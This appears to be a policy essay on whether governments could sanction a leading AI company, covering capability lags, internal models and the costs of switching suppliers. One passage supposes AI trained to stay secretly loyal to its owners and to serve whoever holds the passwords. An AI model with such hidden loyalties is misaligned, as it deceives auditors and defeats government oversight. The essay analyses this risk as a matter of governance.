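Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 4.4 months behind closed models, which can manage tasks twice as long every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as the best open-weight model can, or about 14 hours when the open-weight model can manage eight. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 21, and the closed model could manage tasks that take a person a working month.

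Progress seems to be speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This does not mean that models become useful seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

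### Relying on a firm for protection against it

Cotra compares defence against AI to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If attackers use AI to find flaws in software, defenders need AI to find and fix the flaws first. A government might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect it from that company. Suspending the company would do much more harm than stalling benefit payments, because the country would be open to attack during the suspension.

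Newer models can be much better at hacking than earlier ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network, Zero Energy, to test how well models can hack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run with their safeguards off, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A country whose defenders had only the earlier model might miss attacks that the later ones could find. But AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on this network, so the result does not show whether a rival could replace OpenAI.

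How good a defence has to be also depends on the attacker. Against criminals using open-weight models, the second-best closed model may be good enough. A government would need the leading firm's model mainly to defend against that firm, or against someone who had stolen the model's weights.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company could also keep its best model for itself. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released. OpenAI's figures include one such model, which Mowshowitz describes as a further step beyond GPT-6.2.

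No ministry has built its work around a model that a company uses only internally, so an order to stop using it would at first harm the public very little, unlike an order to withdraw a popular product. But officials may not know what the model can do or how the company is using it, which makes them less likely to detect a breach. Competitors can't study the model either, so they may fall further behind.

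Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. Officials would then know what the leading company had and could use it themselves. But the rule could also put a dangerous hacking tool on the market, and ministries might come to depend on the newly available model.

Outsiders know little about how much companies withhold. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because they help competitors see where it stands. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's curve. Neither curve covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies also test on different text, so a regulator could not tell from the two curves who was ahead.

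### Fewer employees who could refuse or testify

80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar thinks needing so many willing people limits how extreme a project can be. She expects that limit to disappear once a small group can do the same work with AI.

Employees who know about an unlawful order can also report it. Suppose each of them has an independent 2% chance of doing so. If n employees know, the chance that at least one reports it is

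1 − 0.98^n

The chance is about 64% with 50 employees and about 10% with five. If the penalty would cost the company 10, its expected loss falls from 6.4 to about 1, so a breach worth 2 becomes profitable. Real employees influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative. A log of executives' instructions, kept outside the company, could make up for some of the missing witnesses.

Replacing employees with AI might also make a company easier to take over. A court-appointed receiver would worry less about engineers resigning if obedient AI did most of their work, since it would work for whoever had the passwords. The owners could prevent this by training the AI to remain secretly loyal to them. Auditors could look for such loyalties, but Hadshar warns that such audits might also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to disable its AI if a government tried to use it to seize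 power.

### What governments could still do

Forethought's point that governments have far more force than companies would still apply. However capable a model is, it needs chips and electricity, and soldiers can seize a data centre or a power station. If a company threatened the state itself, ministers would have a reason to accept almost any disruption. Forethought expects a government would intervene, though perhaps in haste, if a private company were about to build the first AI as capable as people.

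This is a good reply to the fear that a company could openly defy its government, but it assumes that officials notice the danger in time and that the army can act without the company's help. If the army's drones and planning ran on the company's model, part of the government's force would depend on the company it was meant to control.

Officials might also rely on the company's AI to estimate the harm a sanction would cause. In the 80,000 Hours scenario for 2032, AI systems built by one of the merging companies produce the economic models that predict collapse if the president blocks the merger. A government could reduce both dangers by having some military units and some economists use another supplier's AI.

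More capable AI could also make changing suppliers easier. Agents could convert files, rebuild connections between systems and run thousands of old cases through the new model overnight. In the earlier example of a benefits office, cutting replacement time from 300 days to 100 would lower the public cost of a suspension from just over $6 billion to about $2 billion. Because the government valued the punishment at $3 billion, it would then carry it out. Security approval might still take months, and the office would be unwise to let its old supplier's agents manage the move.

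### How far behind the competitors are

The leading companies were still close together in late 2026. In October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Users ranked them differently on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Google model led there in mid-November, and the best models from Meta and Anthropic were within 20 points of it. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 19-point gap means users would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time.

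The lead also changes often. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder reports that the leader has changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost first place, and that a model typically leads for about seven weeks. Some of these changes were between models from the same company. Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes from one developer to another.

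Open-weight models matter most if all the leading companies break the same law, because nobody can withdraw a model that an office has already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measure how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that open-weight models reach now.

| Models compared with the leader | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
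| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model on hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The best open-weight model is Chinese, so an American agency that refused to use it would have to accept a lag almost twice as long. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government debated and rejected a ban, which could have removed the option of using the model altogether.

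Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. In October, when Artificial Analysis moved to an index based mostly on private tests, the gap between open-weight models and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so a ministry would learn more by trying the model on the ministry's own work.

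### How a wider gap changes the cost of a sanction

The earlier formula for the public cost of a suspension, L = C + h × T, assumed that the replacement was as good as the original. If it is worse, the public keeps losing something after the switch. Let d be that daily loss and G the number of days until a competitor matches the suspended model. Then

L = C + h × T + d × G

Suppose switching again costs the benefits office $50 million and takes 14 days, and the office loses $20 million each day it is without any AI.

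| Situation | d | G | L | Would the government act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement is equally good | 0 | 0 | $0.33 billion | Yes |
| The replacement is half as useful | $10 million | 93 days | $1.26 billion | Yes |
| The replacement is half as useful, and competitors are slower to catch up | $10 million | 300 days | $3.33 billion | No |
| The replacement is half as useful, and the office has three times as much at stake | $30 million | 93 days | $3.68 billion | No |

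With a lag of 93 days, even a useless replacement would not protect the supplier in the original example, because the office can't lose more than the $20 million a day it would lose without any AI. The total would be about $2.2 billion. The government backs down only if competitors take much longer to catch up or the office hands over much more of its work. The office could hand over that much more even if every company's AI improved equally fast, since offices will probably trust better models with more work.

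### Whether competitors would keep up

The case for an unbeatable leader depends mostly on the assumption that competitors' lag would not shrink as progress sped up. If the lag shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the leader's advantage would stay the same. With a doubling time of one month, a lag of about 24 days, instead of 4.4 months, would keep that advantage at a factor of 1.74. Forethought thinks that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how far a company can manage without outsiders, and that nobody yet knows any of these.

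To keep up, competitors can hire the leader's engineers, study its public models and automate their own research. The leader would make its models harder to study by keeping the best one secret, and a shortage of chips could hold back competitors' efforts to automate research.

So far, the number of days by which open-weight models trail the best closed models shows no clear trend. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The other major releases Raschka lists were 95 to 175 days behind when they came out. In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But if AI is now improving faster, even an unchanged lag means a larger difference in ability.

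A better warning sign would be the lag divided by the doubling time, which is 0.8 in Mozilla's figures. If it rose to 3, the leader could manage tasks eight times as long as its competitors could. A company staying ahead for six months would also clearly break the pattern since GPT-4. Regulators could also watch how many people inside a company see the instructions that executives give to AI, and how long the company uses a model internally before releasing it. Only the companies can supply the length of internal use, and without it an outsider could mistake a growing lead for a close race.

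Keeping competitors close in capability also creates risks. AISI points out that because open-weight models lag behind the leading ones, defenders have time to fix software before attackers can download a model that hacks equally well. Cotra adds that companies in a tight race have less time to make their AI safe. A government that wants every supplier to be replaceable may therefore have to accept more risk from the AI itself.
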